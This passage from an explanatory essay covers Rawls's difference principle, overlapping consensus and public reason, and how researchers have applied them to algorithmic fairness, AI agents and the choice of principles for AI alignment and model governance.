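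This result counts against any claim that people who don't know their place in society will naturally choose the difference principle. It is weaker evidence against the argument from reciprocity, because the students were dividing modest sums in a single session and none of them had to spend decades as the worst-off. A majority preference also doesn't show which principle is just. But Rawls's method gives weight to people's considered judgments, so he could not simply dismiss a preference this strong among people who had discussed the options.

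### Nozick and Cohen

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected that any principle requiring a particular distribution will conflict with liberty. Suppose a society has the distribution its principle requires, and a million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. He ends up $250,000 richer, and the spectators freely spent their own money. To maintain the original distribution, the state would have to keep interfering with what people choose to do.

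Rawls replied that the difference principle does not require any particular pattern of holdings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It requires fair rules, including tax rules that people know in advance, and whatever results from following those rules is just. Chamberlain keeps what remains after tax, and the tax interferes with his plans no more than familiar taxes do. This answers the complaint about constant interference, but it does not persuade someone who believes, as Nozick did, that people have full rights over their earnings before any society makes rules about property. Rawls thinks what people own depends on those rules.

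G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher, thought the difference principle allowed too much inequality. A surgeon might happily work full time for 60,000 but refuse to do so for less than 200,000. The higher salary benefits the poorest, because they need surgeons, but it is necessary only because the surgeon insists on it. Citizens of Rawls's just society are supposed to accept the difference principle, and Cohen asks how someone who accepts it can demand a large salary for helping the people it is meant to benefit.

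Defenders of Rawls answer that the principle governs institutions and leaves people free to pursue their own aims within fair rules. Cohen replied that the habits by which people set their pay also deeply affect others' lives, which was one of Rawls's own reasons for starting with institutions. The philosopher Andrew Williams adds that rules of justice must be public, and nobody can easily check whether a surgeon is greedy or finds the work exhausting. That is a good reason not to legally require surgeons to limit their pay demands, but a weaker reason to think they have nothing to justify.

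### What machine learning took

Machine-learning researchers mostly borrowed the difference principle, in the form of a rule for choosing among models. Min-max group fairness makes the error of the worst-served group as small as possible. Let *H* be the set of models a developer could build, *G* the set of groups, and err(*h*, *g*) the share of people in group *g* about whom model *h* is wrong. The developer then chooses the *h* in *H* that minimises

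max { err(*h*, *g*) : *g* ∈ *G* }.

Suppose one group makes up 90% of the population and another makes up 10%.

| | Error in large group | Error in small group | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5% | 20% | 6.5% |
| Model 2 | 9% | 12% | 9.3% |

Min-max compares only each model's highest group error rate, 20% for model 1 and 12% for model 2, and selects model 2. Among a thousand people, model 2 makes eight fewer mistakes about the small group than model 1 and 36 more about the large one. Min-max still has a clear advantage over rules that require equal error rates. A developer can satisfy those rules by making model 1 worse for the large group until both groups have a 20% error rate, but min-max gives no reason to make this change, which helps nobody.

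But the min-max rule leaves out much of what made the difference principle a principle of justice. It compares groups by errors instead of primary goods, so the "worst-off" group may be rich. If the small group consists of wealthy borrowers with complicated finances, a bank using model 2 makes more mistakes about ordinary wage earners so that it can make fewer about the wealthy. The rule also applies to one system instead of the whole basic structure, and it omits the principles that should come before the difference principle. Police software that identifies peaceful protesters may be equally accurate for every group, and min-max would then give no reason to object to it.

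Applying maximin to each system separately can make the worst-off worse off overall. For example, two public services might each choose between an equal and an unequal scheme for groups P and Q. In both services, the equal scheme gives each group 3 units of benefit. The unequal scheme gives P 2 and Q 8 in the first service, and P 8 and Q 2 in the second. Maximin selects the equal scheme both times, so each group ends up with a total of 6. If both services had chosen the unequal scheme, each group would have 10.

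Ulrik Franke described this problem in 2024 as a missing aggregation property of the difference principle. A reply, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), likewise argues that applying the principle locally is not enough to make society fair. The example works because P is worst off in one service and Q in the other. If P came last in both, the unequal schemes would leave it with 4, and the local rule would have protected it. The argument is therefore weaker where the same people do badly everywhere, as poor people often do. But it still shows that a developer cannot tell from a model alone whether it helps the worst-off.

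### Maximin for artificial agents

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, considers building maximin into the goals of a powerful AI that predicts how each person would rate a possible future, from 0 to 1. A utilitarian design would maximise the average rating, and a maximin design would maximise the lowest. Hibbard rejects the maximin version partly because one inconsolable person could absorb all of the AI's efforts. He prefers to apply a function that rises more and more slowly to each rating, then average the results. If the function is the square root, for example, raising someone from 0.04 to 0.09 adds 0.1 to the sum, while raising someone from 0.64 to 0.69 adds only about 0.03. This gives more weight to helping people with low ratings without ignoring everyone else. Rawls avoids the problem of the inconsolable person because he measures how well off people are by their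 primary goods rather than their satisfaction.

*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2024) tested maximin in a simulation where four agents gathered berries, which they could eat or throw to one another. The Rawlsian agents, named RAWL·E, received a reward of 0.4 for improving the lowest well-being in the group and a penalty of 0.4 for passing up a chance to do so. Well-being meant roughly how much longer an agent could survive. The comparison agents also received a reward for throwing berries, but none for helping whoever was worst off.

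In a version where each agent had its own plot and some plots grew more berries, the lowest well-being averaged 10.82 among the RAWL·E agents and 7.18 among the others, over 2,000 runs. The RAWL·E agents also had higher total well-being (59.80 against 51.50) and less inequality, with a Gini index of 0.10 against 0.20, where 0 means perfect equality. The RAWL·E agent that ate least got 4.50 berries, against 3.79 among the others, but that difference was not statistically significant. Runs with RAWL·E agents lasted only slightly longer.

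The agents learned to share, as the reward encouraged. But the total and the minimum rose together, so the simulation resembles the move from A to C in the table of economies, which almost everyone would accept. Rawls and his rivals disagree about the move from C to D, where the average can rise only if the minimum falls.

### Opportunity and liberty in AI systems

Khan and colleagues explain that researchers have also used fair equality of opportunity to justify two metrics. Statistical parity requires a system to select the same share of each group, and equality of odds requires equal rates of correct and mistaken acceptance. These researchers reason that if talent and motivation are equally common in every group, a fair contest should produce equal success. Khan and colleagues observe that Rawls cared about people's chances to develop their abilities from childhood, but a hiring system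 decides long after that. Equality of odds seems especially far from Rawls, because it compares applicants who are already qualified. In Williams's warrior society, a selector could satisfy this metric while choosing hardly anyone from a poor family.

Westerstrand (2024), in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, keeps all of Rawls's principles and their order. Her guidelines first require that AI systems not threaten anyone's basic liberties. They then require that systems used in hiring or education mitigate bias and explain their results, and finally that any inequalities AI affects benefit the least advantaged most. This order gives developers more guidance than an unranked list of values would. For example, a profitable system that suppresses political speech fails the first requirement even if it benefits the poor. Westerstrand acknowledges that the basic liberties can still conflict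 with each other. Mass surveillance, for instance, might prevent assaults but would threaten freedom of thought.

Two of her conclusions are less convincing. She says a bank's lending system fails the difference principle if it mainly benefits shareholders, even when it respects liberties and treats applicants without bias. This again applies the principle to a single system, although taxes on the bank's profits might do more for the poor than a different lending model would. She also says organisations should not use AI in hiring if they cannot meet her conditions on bias and explanation, and she rejects the defence that human recruiters are biased too. That might be right in a just society, but in existing societies, banning a flawed program may leave applicants with a human recruiter who is worse.

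Gabriel works out similar demands but leaves more room for judgment. On his reading, the first principle rules out biased software in public offices and may require a new right to privacy, because Rawls accepted that the list of liberties depends partly on a society's technology. Fair equality of opportunity requires more than removing race or sex from the data, and Gabriel thinks some systems should counteract existing disadvantages. He argues that taxing AI's profits and redistributing them afterwards is not enough to satisfy the difference principle, because a transfer can replace lost income but may not restore the self-respect of someone demeaned by a public system.

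Gabriel notes that these demands may conflict, since treating individuals consistently can produce unequal outcomes for groups. Both demands can sometimes be met, though lexical priority seems to favour consistency because the rule of law belongs to the first principle. The rule of law requires officials to apply the published rules consistently, and a legislature can publish a rule that gives extra weight to applicants from poor families. A hiring system that applies such a rule to everyone treats people consistently and also widens opportunity.

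## Agreement despite different worldviews: overlapping consensus and public reason

A society cannot keep to Rawls's two principles for long unless most of its citizens support them. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls expected the citizens of a just society to share the moral outlook behind his theory, which owed much to Immanuel Kant. He later decided this was unrealistic, because people who are free to think, worship and argue come to different conclusions about God, morality and how to live, and keep disagreeing however long they talk.

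Rawls uses the term "comprehensive doctrine" for a worldview that covers much of life, such as Catholicism, Islam, utilitarianism or Kant's moral philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that only an oppressive state could unite a society around a single comprehensive doctrine, even if that doctrine was liberal. In *Political Liberalism*, he therefore asks how people with different doctrines could support the same principles of justice.

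Rawls does not blame the disagreement on stupidity or selfishness. He thinks honest and intelligent people disagree because of what he calls the burdens of judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* lists six:

- evidence is often complex and conflicting;
- people may agree on what matters but not on how much it matters;
- concepts are vague and have hard cases;
- people's experience of life affects how they weigh evidence and values;
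- there are often good considerations on both sides;
- no institution can make room for every value.

For example, two nurses may agree on every medical fact about assisted dying and still disagree about whether to allow it, because one has watched patients beg to die and the other has watched families pressure them.

A reasonable citizen, in Rawls's sense, accepts that such disagreement will last. She offers others fair terms of cooperation and keeps to them if others do too. She may be certain that her neighbours are wrong about God, but she will not use the law to make them live by her view, even if her side has enough votes to do so.

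This is the basis of Rawls's test for the use of state power, the liberal principle of legitimacy. Citizens exercise political power properly only under a constitution whose essentials they can reasonably expect everyone, as free and equal citizens, to endorse. Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, gives the example of Michael Servetus, whom Geneva burned for heresy in 1553. Servetus could understand why John Calvin wanted to burn him, but nobody could expect him to accept those reasons as a free and equal citizen. Legitimacy requires less than justice does, so a citizen who loses a vote may think the new law is a mistake and still have a duty to obey it.

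### How an overlapping consensus works

Rawls begins with ideas that citizens of a democracy already share through its constitution, its court decisions and its best-known historical documents. The main ones are that citizens are free and equal and that they cooperate on fair terms. A philosopher can use the original position, for instance, to develop these ideas into principles for the basic structure without assuming that any religion or moral theory is true. Rawls calls the result a political conception of justice. He describes it as freestanding because its content does not depend on any comprehensive doctrine.

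Citizens look within their own doctrines for reasons to support a political conception of justice. If all the reasonable doctrines in a society supply such reasons, the society has an overlapping consensus. Citizens must also think the political values important enough to normally outweigh other values that conflict with them.

In 1965, for example, the Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the Catholic Church's bishops, declared that everyone has a right to religious freedom and that constitutional law should recognise it. The council based the right on human dignity, which it said people know through the word of God and through reason. An atheist rejects the appeal to God but can support the same right because she thinks people must work out for themselves what to believe. This example covers only one liberty, whereas a full consensus would cover a whole political conception. Even on this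 liberty, some tension remains. *Les rapports Église–société chez John Rawls* finds the declaration basically compatible with Rawls, but attributes their differences to different views of the human person.

An overlapping consensus differs from a truce, which Rawls calls a modus vivendi. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, Catholics and Protestants tolerated each other only because neither side could win. Two such groups might agree on a constitution like that of the United States, and for a while their society would look the same as one with an overlapping consensus. But if one group grew much larger, it would impose its faith. In *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) says that an agreement based only on group interests depends on "a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies".

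In *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1989) responds to critics who feared that his theory had become "political" in the wrong way, as if it were a compromise between existing groups. He starts from the idea of free and equal citizens and works out what it requires. He then hopes that the main doctrines can support the result, but does not claim that this will happen in every society. A survey of what people already agree on therefore could not identify an overlapping consensus. In a country where every large religion opposed votes for women, for example, it would find wide agreement on denying them the vote.

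Rawls also came to accept that citizens will disagree about which political conception is best. Justice as fairness is only one of several liberal conceptions that can make the use of power legitimate. Each must list basic rights and liberties, give them priority, and ensure that everyone has adequate means to use them. A society that rejected the difference principle in favour of a generous guaranteed minimum could therefore still be legitimate, even if Rawls thought it less than fully just. So a writer on AI ethics who appeals to what all reasonable citizens could accept cannot assume that they would all accept the difference principle.

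### Public reason

Rawls applies the same idea to political argument through public reason, which means justifying decisions on fundamental political questions by values and standards that all citizens can reasonably accept. It binds legislators, candidates for office and all officials, judges most strictly. Ordinary citizens should follow it when they vote by asking which laws they would support if they were legislators. It does not apply to sermons, university seminars, newspapers or dinner conversations. The duty is moral rather than legal, since a law enforcing it would violate freedom of speech.

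The fundamental questions include who may vote, which religions the state tolerates, and how the economy distributes opportunities and wealth. Most decisions about tax rates or national parks are not fundamental. On fundamental questions, Rawls thinks people should appeal to political values such as equal liberty and fair opportunity. For evidence, they should rely on common sense and undisputed science, not on contested economic theories or divination.

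Rawls distinguishes public reason from secular reason. A philosopher might argue, without mentioning God, that homosexual relations are degrading and that the state should ban them. Rawls treats this argument the same way as a religious one, because it depends on a disputed view of the good life. For him, the proper question is whether the ban would infringe the civil rights of free and equal citizens.

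People may still use religious language in politics if they also give adequate public reasons in due course, a condition Rawls calls the proviso. He leaves open how soon those reasons must follow and who must give them. Abraham Lincoln could condemn slavery in biblical terms because the values of freedom and equality supported the same conclusion. Rawls even sees advantages in citizens explaining their doctrines to one another. In a dispute over public money for church schools, each side may doubt the other's loyalty to the constitution, and hearing how the other side's beliefs support it can reassure them.

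Rawls's publicity condition also requires that citizens can know which principles govern their institutions, know that others accept them, and examine the full justification. A government that secretly maximised total welfare while telling people that it respected their rights would fail this condition, even if the deception made everyone happier. Since the state imposes its principles by force, Rawls thinks they should survive public scrutiny and not be a cover for someone's power.

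### Objections

Many critics say that public reason is unfair to religious citizens. A utilitarian and a Catholic must both set aside their deepest convictions, but secular people usually find it easier to restate their views in public terms. The philosopher Gerald Gaus and others therefore prefer a convergence view, on which a law can be legitimate if each citizen has sufficient reason to accept it, even if they share none of their reasons. Rawls's defenders reply that citizens then lose the assurance of arguing from common ground. The proviso removes much of the burden on religious citizens. It still burdens someone whose only argument for a law is religious, but that person wants to coerce others for reasons those others cannot accept, which Rawls set out to prevent.

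Critics also complain that Rawls's definition of "reasonable" settles the result in advance. If the test includes everyone, racists can veto laws against discrimination, but if it includes only people who already believe in freedom and equality, their acceptance of liberal principles is hardly surprising. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz doubted that any stable position exists between requiring actual consent and simply having the right answer. Defenders reply that public reason was never meant to imitate consent, and that people whom Rawls calls unreasonable keep their rights. The reply is fair, but it means that Rawls shows how people committed to free and equal citizenship can justify laws to one another. He offers little to persuade a theocrat, and he acknowledges that his theory does not engage people who see politics as a struggle for the whole truth.

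Critics also ask why the state should avoid taking sides about the good life when people disagree just as deeply about justice. The political philosopher Jonathan Quong answers that disagreements about justice take place on common ground. Two people arguing about inheritance tax may both appeal to fairness and opportunity, whereas an atheist and a Catholic arguing about salvation may share no premise. This answer works well for disputes within Rawls's family of liberal conceptions, but less well for disputes with a libertarian like Nozick, whose view Rawls excludes from that family because it does not guarantee everyone adequate means.

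Public reason may also fail to settle some questions. Abortion and the treatment of animals seem to depend on who or what has moral standing, and shared political values offer little guidance on that. Where several answers are reasonable, citizens can vote. Where public reason gives no answer, its defenders suggest postponing the decision or finding a compromise, but some decisions cannot be postponed.

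### Choosing principles for AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) applies these ideas to alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values. He argues that the main task is to find principles that people with different beliefs can regard as fair, rather than to discover the true morality and program it into machines. He doubts that any existing moral theory is wholly true. Even if one were, its supporters could not convince everyone else by evidence and argument, so building it into powerful AI would impose their values on others. He concludes that the problem is "political not metaphysical", a phrase he takes from Rawls.

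Gabriel considers three ways to find principles for AI that people with different worldviews can accept, one of which is to look for an overlapping consensus. Each society could align AI with its own public principles of justice, which Americans already appeal to when they criticise parole software as unfair. But some societies accept oppressive practices, societies with different principles come into conflict, and AI may be as hard to divide along national borders as the internet has been. Gabriel therefore looks for global principles and thinks human rights are the best candidate, because people support them for reasons drawn from African, Islamic, Confucian and Western traditions.

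Human rights provide only limited guidance, however. Most people agree on rights against violence, but these do not specify what an AI should try to achieve. Rights to goods such as health care provide more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat individuals, so it isn't obvious what they require of a chatbot.

Gabriel also looks at a review of 84 AI ethics documents, in which Anna Jobin and colleagues found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. However, the documents differed in what they meant by these words. Companies wrote the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation. Gabriel says it may be premature to talk of an overlapping consensus on AI. Even a larger and more representative review would be closer to the survey that Rawls rejected,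 because it would record agreement without showing that its terms are fair.

Gabriel's next method is the veil of ignorance, which Weidinger and colleagues later tested. He expects people behind it to want AI to be safe, to avoid actions that benefit nobody, and probably to leave room for human control. He suggests more tentatively that they might also insist that AI benefit the least well-off most. On a global scale, that would mean no AI counts as aligned until it helps the world's poorest people. He also thinks people would choose different principles for a personal assistant than for a system that runs public services.

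The remaining method is social choice, which combines individual views into a collective decision. This runs into mathematical trouble. Suppose three people rank three principles for an AI:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

If two of three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, majority voting gives no consistent ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings violates at least one of a few mild conditions. Adding up preferences can also ignore how benefits are distributed. Gabriel is more hopeful about public discussion followed by a vote, because people would have actually endorsed the principles. But someone must first decide who votes, and whether they vote as individuals or through states.

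Gabriel suggests combining the methods, which makes sense because they serve different purposes. The veil of ignorance can test whether a principle is biased, but an imaginary choice gives nobody the authority to impose it. A vote can give that authority, even if the principle is unfair. Gabriel adds that the process should allow for the possibility that most people today are wrong about some moral question, as most people once were about slavery.

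### Explaining automated decisions

While Gabriel asks who should choose an AI system's principles, Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, asks what the system's operator owes the people it affects. Suppose a bank's software refuses someone a loan. The bank explains how the software works and how accurate it is, but the applicant says she doesn't trust machine learning. The explanation is a formality if the bank's standards always prevail, but if the applicant's always do, she can veto even an accurate and fair system. Binns proposes that the bank justify its system by standards of evidence and fairness that all reasonable people could accept.

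Public reason restricts both how people can defend an algorithm and how they can object to changes in it. A rental agency could not defend software that had learned from landlords to reject members of a particular religion, and a tenant who had benefited from that bias could not complain when the agency removed it. Public reason also affects what counts as good evidence. Even if women drive more safely than men on average, people may reasonably disagree about whether an insurer can use that correlation when sex does not cause safe driving.

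Some machine-learning models are too complex for anyone to explain fully. Binns replies that simpler models often exist, and that people may care more about what a system is trying to achieve than about how it reaches each result. If an operator can say only that a neural network produced the decision, people may conclude that the justification has failed. Rawls's publicity condition supports a similar distinction between a system's principles and its code. A benefits agency could publish all its code and still hide its principles if outsiders could not tell how it weighs wrongful refusals against fraud.

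Binns's proposal goes further than Rawls's view. Rawls limits public reason to fundamental political questions, which include the laws on discrimination in lending but not one bank's lending decision. Binns relies on broader accounts that extend public reason to private organisations, though he accepts that governments should meet stricter standards than companies. His proposal fits public agencies best. Even there, several systems will often be acceptable, because reasonable people can disagree about how many wrongful refusals are too many.

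### General-purpose models and company power

A general-purpose language model raises the problem on a larger scale, since one developer's choices affect how it answers people of every religion and political view. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) examines three ways of giving AI moral judgment: collecting opinions from large numbers of people, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and training it on written principles. It concludes that none of these methods gives people who reasonably disagree with a model's answers good reason to accept those answers. Asking people for ratings does not give them a say in how the developer uses those ratings, even though the methods may look democratic.

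Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that two common aims for AI, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", leave too much open when a system affects people with competing claims. If a landlord asks an assistant to write to a tenant, for example, the landlord's intentions don't determine what the assistant owes the tenant. Gabriel and Keeling also think these aims lack the right kind of justification, because their supporters neglect the need to justify AI systems to the people they affect. They propose aligning AI with principles that come from fair processes.

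A related approach draws on contractualism, the view that moral rules are those people would agree to under suitable conditions. Because working out such an agreement for every decision would take too long, the cognitive scientist Sydney Levine and colleagues developed resource-rational contractualism, in which a person or machine with limited time uses simpler rules to approximate the agreement. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest a version centred on impartial deliberation. This change matters because real bargains favour whoever has least to lose by walking away, the problem Rawls designed the veil of ignorance to remove.

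*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Gabriel, 2025) argues that developers represent values too thinly. A record of preferences cannot distinguish someone who values friendship from someone addicted to scrolling. Written principles can be so vague that a moderation system following them bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur. The paper proposes "thick" models that also record why people value things and how their values fit together.

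The proposal bears on Rawls's approach, although he is not its target. Rawls deliberately keeps political values separate from people's deeper reasons for holding them. That separation suits a system that decides who receives a public benefit, but a personal assistant needs more information, because it cannot help someone live by her religion without understanding it. However, deciding which desires reflect real values may require a disputed view of the good life. Edelman and colleagues say that their models would leave people free to choose their values, but people will sometimes disagree about whether a desire reflects a value or an addiction.

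Developers already publish documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, mostly explains the reasons for the conduct Anthropic wants and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. It mentions veils of ignorance and the golden rule as ideas that can help Claude think about ethics. Anthropic also wants Claude to act, where feasible, in ways that a very wide range of people could reasonably accept. OpenAI reorganised its own document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. Publishing such documents goes some way towards publicity. But instructing a model to look for widely acceptable answers does not give the public a say in the document that contains the instruction.

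Whether the public is entitled to a say depends partly on whether Rawls's test of legitimacy covers the power these companies exercise. One answer is that it does not, because Rawls's principle concerns the power that citizens exercise over one another through the state. A company cannot imprison anyone for rejecting its model's values, and its customers can use another model. Rawls also leaves churches, universities and the media free to follow their own values. A society with different models might respect disagreement better than one that required every model to follow the same principles.

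The other answer is that power can be hard to escape even when no law enforces it. A job applicant does not choose which model an employer uses, and switching assistants does little good if a few companies make nearly all of them. Gabriel argues that AI systems within the basic structure must meet a standard of public justification. Some philosophers extend public reason to every use of coercive power, including its use by private organisations.

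The first answer seems right about a chatbot that people can freely choose or ignore, and the second about a model that a public agency uses to decide claims. The agency must be able to justify the model's standards to the public, whoever wrote them. For a private model that most people cannot avoid, Rawls's test applies most directly to the laws that allow one company so much influence. Citizens could reasonably demand that those laws limit the company's power or give the public some control over it, even if they did not object to the values the company had chosen.
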